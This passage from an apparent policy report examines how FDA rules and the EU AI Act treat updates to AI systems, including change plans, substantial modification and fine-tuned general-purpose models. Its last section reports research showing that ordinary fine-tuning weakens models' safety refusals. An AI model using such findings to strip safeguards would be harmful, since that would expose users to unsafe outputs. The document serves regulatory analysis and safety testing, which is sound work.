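A harder objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check whether the maker followed the protocol. The evidence that FDA would have reviewed in a new submission stays in the maker's files. The public summary may leave out trade secrets, and when the maker next files a submission, FDA does not intend to re-examine whether changes made under the plan were adequate. The auditors of pymetrics found a similar weakness, in that nothing in the company's software prevented an employee from releasing an untested model. FDA has much stronger powers than those auditors, but it can punish a breach of the protocol only if it learns of the breach.

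IMVARIA's staff published the results for Fibresolve version 2, including the margin and the overlap with the earlier test, so readers can judge the evidence, but they kept the full model design and training procedure private. FDA's guidance already recommends that labelling describe each change and summarise the device's current performance. If makers also published the results of every comparison the protocol requires, hospitals could see whether a device was slowly getting worse, and makers would not have to reveal how the model works.

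### Monitoring devices in use

Testing before release cannot show how an update will perform on future patients. FDA expects makers to monitor safety and effectiveness when they make changes under a plan, and asks how they will track adverse events for each update and detect declining performance in particular groups. Under section 515C, it can also require a maker to give notice if the device stops working as intended.

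The wider policy was unsettled in mid-2026. In September 2025, FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. Congress then told the agency, in its 2026 appropriations, to assess its existing powers and report within 90 days on any legal changes it needs to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of those involved want FDA to have new powers, while others consider its present ones adequate.

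Monitoring every device closely would be expensive. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a Paragon Health Institute paper, proposes concentrating on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to the general safety rules. A frequently retrained device could well belong in the first group, depending on what it does.

Monitoring also matters for bio-creep, because the policies that Feng and colleagues tested depend on a steady supply of new cases with known diagnoses, collected while the device is in use. A maker without such data has to reuse data from old test patients, as IMVARIA did, or wait until it has enough new cases.

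## What the EU AI Act requires when a high-risk system changes

The EU AI Act also lets a provider plan changes in advance, but for most high-risk systems no regulator approves the plan. The provider assesses its own system and later judges whether a change goes beyond what that assessment covered.

### Who assesses which system

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The product rule applies when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, such as many medical devices.

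Under the procedure called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, then declares that the system conforms. Under the other procedure, a notified body examines both and issues a certificate. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the current rules:

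| System | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and education | Internal control |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied the official technical standards | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system where standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | Notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The procedure in that product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

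If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs a notified body, a public market surveillance authority takes that role.

The choice of procedure matters most after the system is on sale. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a product, and the notified body must reassess the system before extending the certificate. Under Annex VII, the provider must also tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment.

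Internal control has neither safeguard. A hiring tool that its provider never substantially modifies needs no assessment after its first, whereas an employer in New York City needs a new bias audit every year. The Commission can bring hiring tools and other Annex III systems under the notified-body procedure, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

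### Dates, and systems already on the market

The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

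A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A recital of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", so largely the same test decides when an old system loses its exemption. The vendor of an old hiring tool can therefore avoid the high-risk requirements by leaving the tool alone, but must meet all of them if it makes a major improvement.

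According to the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption extends to later "units" of the same "type and model", as long as the design remains unchanged. This is easy to apply to an X-ray machine but much harder to apply to a vendor that trains a separate model for each employer. The regulation does not settle whether "design" includes the trained model or only the code and training procedure. If it includes the trained model, each new customer's model needs an assessment. Otherwise, the vendor could keep producing exempt models for new customers for years.

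### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification only if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the provider has put the system on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

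The 2026 regulation did not change this definition.

The requirements concern risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It is unclear whether a change "affects" compliance with them only when the system no longer complies, or also when the provider's earlier evidence no longer establishes that it does. The wider meaning makes more sense, because under the narrower one a provider would have to reassess the system to find out whether it needed reassessment. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 128* supports the wider meaning, since it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding by themselves.

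"Intended purpose" means the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the existing customer continues to use it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), traces the idea to older EU product law. Under the Commission's "Blue Guide" to that law, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment and raises the level of risk. The guide does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

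### Planned changes to systems that continue to learn

Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means that will keep the system compliant. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include these changes, so customers should learn of them too.

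The exemption resembles the FDA's authorisation of change plans for medical devices, but the Act does not expressly require a test protocol with pass marks. Under internal control, no authority has to read the plan before the system goes on sale.

Recital 128 describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so a vendor whose engineers retrain a model every January may fall outside the exemption for continued learning. The vendor can still argue that the retraining is not a substantial modification, because it planned the change in the first assessment. Read literally, the Act is stricter about automatic learning than about manual retraining. The provider must have "pre-determined" and documented changes made by automatic learning, but need only have "foreseen or planned" those made by manual retraining. This difference has little justification,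 since either kind of retraining can produce a model that treats people differently.

### When the customer becomes the provider

A change can also transfer legal responsibility. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for filtering CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system. A separate test, based on computing power, applies to companies that modify the general-purpose model itself.

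The new provider takes on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider is no longer responsible as provider for that system, but it must help the new one. Under the 2026 regulation, this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The regulation also allows authorities to fine an original provider that does not cooperate.

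An original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This opt-out is useful to the maker of a general chatbot but hardly helps the vendor of a hiring tool, because a hiring tool is high-risk from the start.

A customer needs to know which changes the vendor planned for in its assessment before it can tell whether its own change is substantial. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the vendor that it has modified a system, so a vendor could lose its status as provider without knowing it.

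### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse evidence about the system's performance throughout its life, following a plan in the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems begin.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the authorities.

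Monitoring can catch problems that the definition of substantial modification leaves out. If a different mix of people starts applying for a job, a hiring tool's results may become much less fair, but nobody has to reassess the tool because nobody has changed it. However, the tool's logs may not go back far enough to reveal a slow change. Deployers must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An employer that keeps them for only six months could not use them to compare this year's model with last year's.

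### Four changes to one hiring tool

Schnurr applies the rules to a hypothetical retailer that buys a hiring tool, which has passed a conformity assessment for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer later uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them, because they give the tool a new purpose, new kinds of data and a new function. Four smaller changes are harder to classify.

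#### Using it for more jobs

The retailer does not change the software but starts using it for every vacancy, including jobs in accounting and management. The assessed purpose covered only entry-level retail jobs, so this use falls outside it. At the least, the retailer is breaking its duty to follow the instructions for use.

It is less clear that the retailer has made a substantial modification, because Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system" and the retailer has changed only how it uses one. But under Article 25, a company already becomes the provider if it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, and Schnurr notes that this requires no technical change. A hiring tool can presumably also acquire a new purpose without new code.

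It is also unclear how much a system's purpose must change for the change to be substantial. Schnurr would presume that a move from one use listed in Annex III to another is substantial, but finds the answer ambiguous when a company extends a single listed use, as here. The extension could matter a great deal to applicants, because a profile of a good shop assistant may be a poor guide to who would make a good accountant.

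#### Retraining on the latest twelve months

The human resources department periodically retrains the model on the past year's applications, and the differences in its performance between demographic groups change slightly. If the vendor planned this retraining in its first assessment, and the results stay within the limits it set, the change is not substantial. If the vendor did not plan it, the change is substantial if the shift in performance affects compliance, but the Act gives no figure for how large a shift that takes.

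Suppose the vendor's documentation requires an impact ratio of at least 0.85 for women after each retraining. A new model with a ratio of 0.88 is within the plan, but one with 0.82 is not. The retailer cannot call the lower result foreseen just because the vendor had foreseen the retraining. The Act sets no minimum ratio, however, so the vendor could have chosen a limit of 0.70, which both models would meet.

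If the retraining counts as a substantial modification, a retailer with little technical expertise becomes the provider and must carry out a conformity assessment. If it does not, the vendor remains responsible for a model that it did not train and may never have tested. The vendor could reduce this risk by having its software test every retrained model and block any that fails, a check that pymetrics' release system lacked.

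#### Changing the weights and the cut-off

The department uses controls the vendor supplied to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. Schnurr points out that this may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

The vendor clearly foresaw that customers would use the controls, but it may not have assessed every setting they could choose. Ten criteria with five possible weights each give almost 9.8 million combinations. The vendor cannot test them all, but it can restrict the range and test a sample that includes the extremes. A sensible rule would treat settings within the tested range as planned and any others as unplanned. The Act contains no such rule, and the vendor has a commercial reason to offer customers a wider range of settings than it has tested.

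#### Replacing the underlying model

The vendor moves the tool to a newer general-purpose model, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The vendor is already the provider, so no duties pass to the retailer. A change of this size plausibly affects compliance even if average accuracy improves, because some groups of applicants may do worse. The vendor would then need a new assessment unless it had foreseen the change of model.

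It is hard to say what a vendor must do to foresee a change of model. A vendor that writes only that it "may adopt newer models" has anticipated the change but not its effects, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A vendor has a much stronger claim to have foreseen the change if its plan sets out the tests and pass marks for any replacement. The exemption for systems that continue to learn is a poor fit, because the vendor has replaced the old model rather than letting it learn.

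Vendors often try a new version on some of their users before switching everyone to it. Schnurr notes that it is unclear whether such a trial counts as development or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in those conditions, which includes a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. There is good reason to require that procedure, because an applicant whom the trial version ranks too low can miss out on a job.

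### A permitted update that upsets other systems

Schnurr's second example concerns a hospital that has connected four high-risk systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B advises on the dose of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It is more sensitive for patients whom A rated as high-risk, and less sensitive for the others to avoid false alarms.
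- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's results.

The vendor of A recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, as its change plan allows, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people. The recalibration alone is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C validated their products with A's old scores. If the same score now stands for a different level of risk, B and C may both perform worse.

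Suppose the update moves 100 patients out of A's high-risk class, and 20 of them later deteriorate. If C detects 90 per cent of deteriorating patients on its sensitive setting and 70 per cent on its ordinary one, it now detects 14 of the 20 instead of 18. Four more patients deteriorate without an alarm, although A has improved and nobody has changed C.

Read literally, the Act doesn't require anyone to carry out a new conformity assessment, because A's vendor planned its change and the other vendors made none. One could argue that the four products together form a larger system and that the hospital is its provider because it connected them. Schnurr doesn't settle where the modification lies or who is responsible for it.

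Other duties help only partly. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but the vendors of A and C may have no contract with each other if the hospital linked their products itself. Article 72 extends monitoring to interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but C's vendor can do this properly only if it hears about A's update.

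The hospital is best placed to prevent the problem. Before it lets B and C use the new scores, it could run the old and new versions of A on the same patients and count how many change class. A's vendor could make this possible by giving notice of each update and keeping the old version available for a time. The Commission could recommend both steps in its guidance on planned changes.

### Whether unpredictable change within limits is foreseen

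If a system adjusts itself every night in response to users' feedback, its provider cannot know what the model will look like in six months. The provider can state only that accuracy will remain above 90 per cent and that the software will restore an earlier version if accuracy falls below that level.

Article 43(4)'s exemption for predetermined changes arguably covers changes that stay within limits the provider set in advance. A stricter reading would require the provider to determine the change itself, but the exemption would then cover almost nothing, because a provider that knew exactly what a system would learn could build it in from the start. Article 43(4) also refers to planned changes in a system's "performance", which are most naturally described as a range. Schnurr accepts that learning from users can qualify if the provider anticipated and assessed it, and if the results stay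 within the limits of the risk assessment.

The lenient reading is better, but it protects people only against changes that the limits cover. Suppose a tool starts out 90 per cent accurate for both men and women, and after several months of learning is 96 per cent accurate for men and 84 per cent for women. If it assesses equal numbers of men and women, its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent, so a limit on overall accuracy would miss the change. A provider should be able to call a change foreseen only if it set limits for the groups and types of error at stake, and checks them often enough to act.

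### Whether a broad first assessment is a loophole

Because the first assessment determines which changes count as planned, a provider has a reason to make it broad. The retailer's vendor could have declared from the start that its tool was for all jobs, with yearly retraining, any setting of the weights and any suitable underlying model. None of the four changes would then be clearly unplanned. Schnurr describes the breadth of the assessment as a strategic choice, which determines who bears the burden of reassessment later.

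A broad assessment can be legitimate. The provider must show that the system meets the requirements for everything the assessment covers, so a provider that claims to cover all jobs should have evidence for accountants as well as shop assistants. A provider that gathers this evidence protects applicants better than one that tests the system for a single job and reassesses it later.

A provider can easily write a broad description of planned changes without collecting evidence to match. A notified body might object, but under internal control the first outsider to read the file may be a market surveillance authority, which can demand it with a reasoned request, perhaps years after the tool went on sale. An authority could close most of this loophole by treating a change as planned only if the file contains a test for it.

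### When a changed system is still the same system

The Act does not separately define when two versions are the same system, so in practice the rule on substantial modification determines this. A hiring tool that its vendor retrains every year according to plan is legally the same system after five years, even though its parameters may be entirely different. An unaltered copy of the tool may count as a new system if a retailer uses it to choose staff for promotion.

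This makes sense if the rule is meant to identify when old evidence no longer applies. A regulator needs to know whether the first assessment still supports a conclusion about the system, not whether the system is "really" the same. The evidence for a retrained model can remain valid if the assessment tested the retraining procedure and each new model passes the same checks. But an assessment of a system used for recruitment provides little evidence about using it for promotion decisions, however similar the software is.

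The approach works less well for gradual change. As with bio-creep in medical devices, each update may be too minor to affect compliance even though the total change is large. Article 3(23) helps a little because it refers to the "initial" conformity assessment, which implies a comparison with the original system instead of the latest version. But it refers to "a change", in the singular, so a provider could insist on judging each update alone.

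The Act is even less clear about models that differ between customers. A vendor that trains one model for a bank and another for a supermarket has supplied two models rather than modified a system after sale, and the Act does not state whether they are one system or two. The provider must draw up a declaration of conformity for "each high-risk AI system" and register Annex III systems in an EU database, so a vendor with 500 customers might need 500 declarations or only one.

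A single declaration for all the models is practical, but justified only if the assessment covers the training procedure and the test that every model must pass, as the Northeastern audit of pymetrics did. Separate declarations would give each customer evidence about its own model, but a vendor assessing itself 500 times might soon fill in a template with little examination of each model.

Article 42 gives providers some reason to adapt models to each customer. If a provider trains and tests a system on data that reflect the setting where it will be used, authorities presume that it meets the requirement that its data suit that setting. A hospital model trained and tested on data from the hospital's own patients could qualify for this presumption. The presumption covers only that requirement, so the provider would still have to show that the local model is accurate and robust.

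### How strict the test should be

Schnurr favours a flexible reading of "substantial modification". Companies update AI systems constantly, and if routine updates required a new conformity assessment, some would stop improving their products. A vendor might also save up its updates for one large release a year, leaving known faults in use for months. Schnurr therefore wants the definition to exclude routine changes, and adds that monitoring duties apply in any case. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from flexible rules, gave support or input to CERRE's series, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

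One argument for strict reassessment is that most of these systems receive little outside scrutiny. A self-assessed hiring tool has no certificate to renew, and rejected applicants can rarely tell that a vendor has changed the model. Only a substantial modification forces the provider to repeat the assessment, so if providers can classify most changes as routine, they may never have to reassess the system.

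Strict reassessment rules would also burden some providers much less than others, which weakens the argument for flexibility. A medical device maker may have to wait for a notified body, so frequent reassessment could seriously delay useful updates. A hiring vendor assesses its own system and avoids that wait. If authorities follow the Blue Guide, the vendor can also reuse its evidence on anything the update leaves unchanged. Its main work is testing the new version and updating the technical file, and a careful company would do much of that anyway.

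A reasonable compromise is to expect providers to test every update but require a new assessment only when the results fall outside the planned limits or the system's purpose changes. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the burden on companies. The added burden would be modest if providers had kept the original version, or its outputs on a fixed set of cases, because they could then compare the current system with the original directly.

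### Guidelines and standards

The Commission is legally required to issue guidelines on how the rules on substantial modification work in practice. Its online text of *Article 96* sets no deadline for them, although it requires guidance on how the Act fits with product law by 1 August 2027. The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among its planned guidelines, and Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026.

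On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, after missing an initial deadline in February, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The guidelines help a company decide whether the rules apply to its system, which is a different question from whether an update needs a new assessment.

Harmonised technical standards, which give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance, were also behind schedule when the EU adopted the amending regulation in July 2026. If neither these standards nor the Commission's substitute specifications exist when the rules begin to apply, providers of biometric systems will not be able to use internal control.

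Schnurr proposes that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not qualify. They would cover changes to the model, to the surrounding system (such as new tools or data sources), to safeguards such as content filters, and to human oversight. A company could then look up a case like the retailer's new weights instead of arguing from the definition.

The Commission has drafted similar guidance for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification in nearly the same way. Under the draft, the test is whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The draft includes worked examples of updates that count as substantial modifications and updates that do not. Schnurr recommends adopting the method but not the thresholds, because the AI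 Act also covers matters such as bias and human oversight. For the retailer's yearly retraining, the guidelines would have to specify how large a shift between groups of applicants a provider may treat as routine.

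## General-purpose models fine-tuned by their customers

A company that wants a hiring tool or a medical chatbot usually adapts a general-purpose language model, which can write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject, rather than training its own from scratch. The developer of this base model may have tested it thoroughly before release, but the public uses the adapted versions, which can behave quite differently.

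### How one base model becomes many systems

Suppose a recruitment agency builds a tool that grades CVs. The agency fine-tunes a base model on 20,000 of its own past assessments and writes a system prompt telling the model to prefer applicants with unbroken careers. The tool also looks up the client's job description, and a filter deletes any mention of age from the output. Each of these steps can change who gets an interview. The preference for unbroken careers would probably count against women who had taken time off to raise children, even if the fine-tuned model otherwise treated men and women alike.

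How much of this the base developer can see depends on who runs the model. If the agency downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer sees none of it. If the developer runs the model as an online service, the developer holds the fine-tuned weights and receives the system prompt and the looked-up text with each request. It could also test the fine-tuned model if its contract with the agency allows. It still can't see the agency's filter or what recruiters do with the grades.

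Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with blended soup, where it is hard to tell which ingredient made it taste wrong, or whether the combination did. Publishing the base model's weights does not solve this problem, because it lets an auditor examine the model but not the software that each customer has built around it.

There are also far too many adapted models for any developer to test them all. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, found almost 50,000 models on the public repository Hugging Face whose makers had used a low-compute form of fine-tuning and uploaded a usable configuration file. More than 13,000 of these started from the Qwen family of base models.

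### An experiment with 235 fine-tuned models

Researchers reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Taraghi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning methods that need little compute have the same effect and also change how a model treats social groups.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions. The training data came from UltraChat 200K and UltraFeedback, two popular collections of ordinary conversations that other researchers had already cleaned. They used four fine-tuning methods. LoRA and IA³ add small trainable components inside the model, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the model itself unchanged and learn a sequence of numbers that the software adds to its input.

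This produced 235 fine-tuned models. The researchers tested them for safety in 11 hazard categories, such as child abuse and adult content. They tested for bias with questions that probe for stereotypes in nine areas, including nationality and sexual orientation.

| Base model | Developer's earlier safety training | Effect of fine-tuning on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Two dedicated stages | Comparatively stable |
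| Qwen 2.5 7B | Training data chosen partly for safety | Modest gains |
| Gemma 7B | Safety considered when choosing data | Steepest decline |
| Mistral 7B | None reported | Most variable |

The two models with the most explicit safety training degraded least, though four models are too few to establish a rule. Among the fine-tuning methods, LoRA and IA³ were generally safer, while the two prompt-based methods more often reduced both safety and fairness.

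A decline in a single category often did not show in the average score, and models that became safer did not reliably become fairer. A company that checks only whether its model still refuses dangerous requests therefore learns little about bias.

Taraghi and colleagues also fine-tuned 96 models on programming exercises. Overall, these models were less safe and less fair than the base models, but matched comparisons with the models fine-tuned on conversations showed little difference between the two kinds of data. The models in both experiments were small and dated from 2024, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that many companies now use.

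### Medical and customer-service models

Other studies tested models adapted to particular fields. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were adapted from on questions in ten high-risk medical categories.

| Base model | Fine-tuned version | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraMedical | 1.6% | 61.2% |
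| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical-Finetuned | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen after fine-tuning | 20.7% | 26.9% |

The models in the first two rows share a base model and a field, yet one gave unsafe answers almost 13 times as often as the other. Knowing only that a model is Llama fine-tuned for medicine is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave.

Starting with a larger model does not necessarily limit the loss of safety from fine-tuning. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compares two sizes of Qwen 3 with medical versions of each. The safety score fell from 5.60 for the original to 4.50 for the medical version at 8 billion parameters, and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion.

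The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while three other medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) became less safe. This does not contradict the 61.2 per cent above, because the questions were different and the versions of UltraMedical may have been too. However, a hospital that had read only the robot study would have thought UltraMedical was a safe choice.

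*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) found the same disagreement in a larger study of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. The fine-tuned versions often improved on one safety test and declined on another.

Fine-tuning on very little data can change a model. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes chat models fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of real messages from a booking service's customer support. On average, the models firmly refused 42.6 per cent of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning and less than 10 per cent afterwards. The decline was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal information.

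A likely reason is that training examples of this kind nearly always show the model answering, so it learns to answer. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more technical explanation, in which refusals depend on a small part of the model's internal structure and new training overwrites it. The paper notes that other researchers dispute this because they found safety and ability harder to separate.

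Refusal rates can be misleading because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. Seth and colleagues therefore separately count how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. Refusals are mostly irrelevant to the recruitment agency, which needs to calculate impact ratios to find out whom its tool rejects.

A safety test of one fine-tuned model may not show how other models fine-tuned the same way will behave. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that trivial changes in the set-up can alter the safety result, and recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the test. A developer needs those repeats to learn what a type of fine-tuning usually does, but a customer that will release only one model mainly needs to test that model.

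### The one-third compute threshold

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act does not specify when a customer that modifies the model takes on these duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat the customer as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The main indicator of such a change is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A customer normally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

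The threshold still stands. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure but presents it as a firm rule, while the guidelines call it an "indicative criterion". The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have final authority. They matter more now than when they were published because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce model providers' duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

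#### A worked example

For example, a customer might fine-tune a model on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) when the original training used 15 trillion. If each token takes the same amount of compute in both cases, the threshold is a third of 15 trillion, or 5 trillion tokens. The customer has used one 50,000th of that.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that the guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications count together toward the threshold. This hardly matters for this customer, which would need about 960 years to reach the threshold even if it fine-tuned the model on another 100 million tokens every week. The question matters more for a company that further trains an existing model on trillions of tokens in several stages.

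Customers often do not know how much compute the developer used. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Suppose the model above has 8 billion parameters and no systemic risk. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, its original training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the usual threshold would be a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The substitute threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly a seventh of the usual one. A customer whose supplier does not disclose the figure can therefore face a stricter threshold than one whose supplier does, but the 100-million-token job would still be about 7,000 times too small to reach it.

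#### Why the Commission set it so high

The Commission did not think every modification should make the customer a provider. It cited the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls". It added in its FAQ that a high threshold lets most companies build on existing models without an excessive burden.

The guidelines say a modification above the threshold should bring new duties because it will probably have used a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright. If the original model had systemic risk, its developer also could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change that risk. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

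Crossing the compute threshold also has limited consequences. For an ordinary model, the new provider has to document only its own modification and the data it used. It must evaluate the model and reduce its risks only if the original was a model with systemic risk. Lowering the threshold would therefore mostly create more documentation, and would not by itself make the recruitment agency test its tool for bias. The separate rules for high-risk systems require that testing regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used.

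### Compute as a proxy for changed behaviour

The experiments suggest that compute is a poor predictor of how much a model's behaviour will change. Assuming 200 tokens per exchange, the 5,000 booking-support exchanges contained a million tokens. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, one pass through that set uses one five-millionth of the threshold compute, yet most of the firm refusals disappeared. The results of Taraghi and colleagues depended heavily on the method and the base model, neither of which can be determined from a compute figure.

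The threshold also misses changes that involve no training. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4, adding its own prompts and access to clients' documents. The company concluded that it was not a model provider because it had not significantly changed the model's risk. That seems right under the guidelines, however much the prompts and documents change the answers.

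*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, proposes measuring behaviour directly. An assessor could compare the original and modified models' scores for different abilities, or their answers to each question. Comparing answers can reveal changes that the scores miss. If both models answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but make entirely different mistakes, their scores are equal, although one is right and the other wrong on 40 questions. The study sets no cut-off for how much change makes a new model, leaving that decision to policymakers.

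Compute does have practical advantages. A customer can estimate it before starting work, and an authority can check the estimate. A behavioural threshold would require every customer to test its model to find out whether the rules applied, and the parties would first have to agree on the tests. Khan and colleagues' results show how much the outcome could depend on the choice of tests. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose a hybrid legal test that does not rely on compute alone.

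The threshold is a defensible way to decide who must document a model, but using it to decide whether the base model's safety results still hold after fine-tuning would be a serious mistake. A customer far below the threshold may still have good reason to test the model again.

### Who should test the adapted system

The base developer could fine-tune its own model on typical data before release, such as medical, legal and customer service data, and publish the results. Doing this once would serve all its customers, and the developer could repair a fragile model before anyone built on it. Covering ten fields with four methods, each repeated three times, would take 120 fine-tuned models. Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned 235 models on shared university computers, although each would cost far more with a large commercial model.

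Such tests can warn customers but cannot give them assurance. For the two medical versions of Llama 3.1, the range would be 4.8 to 61.2 per cent unsafe answers, too wide for a hospital to learn much about its own version. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether a developer could instead calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model, but they know of no technique for this and doubt that one will appear soon.

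Customers can test the version they will use. Seth and colleagues argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure its effects. The simplest method is to ask the base model and the finished system the same questions. A few dozen questions would reveal a collapse like UltraMedical's. A rise in unsafe answers from 1.6 to 4.8 per cent is harder to detect. With 100 questions, the customer would expect about two unsafe answers before fine-tuning and five after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, it would expect 16 before and 48 after, which is much less likely to be chance.

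Small companies may lack the skill to test the models they fine-tune, and any company that wants to launch a product has a reason to choose an easy test. Shared software helps with the lack of skill. For example, Seth and colleagues' library runs seven safety benchmarks on any model the user supplies. Shared software does less to stop companies from choosing easy tests, so a regulator or industry body would have to prescribe a minimum set.

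An outside auditor could examine the whole supply chain, from the base model to the final decision. Neumann and Singh favour this because testing each component separately misses the effects of combining them, while testing only the final output does not reveal the cause of a problem. In the recruitment example, an auditor could remove the instruction about unbroken careers and run the same CVs again to find out whether that instruction caused a gap between men and women.

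This kind of audit is expensive and needs the cooperation of companies that may have no contract with one another. It is also harder when an AI agent chooses its tools as it works, since the chain may differ between requests.

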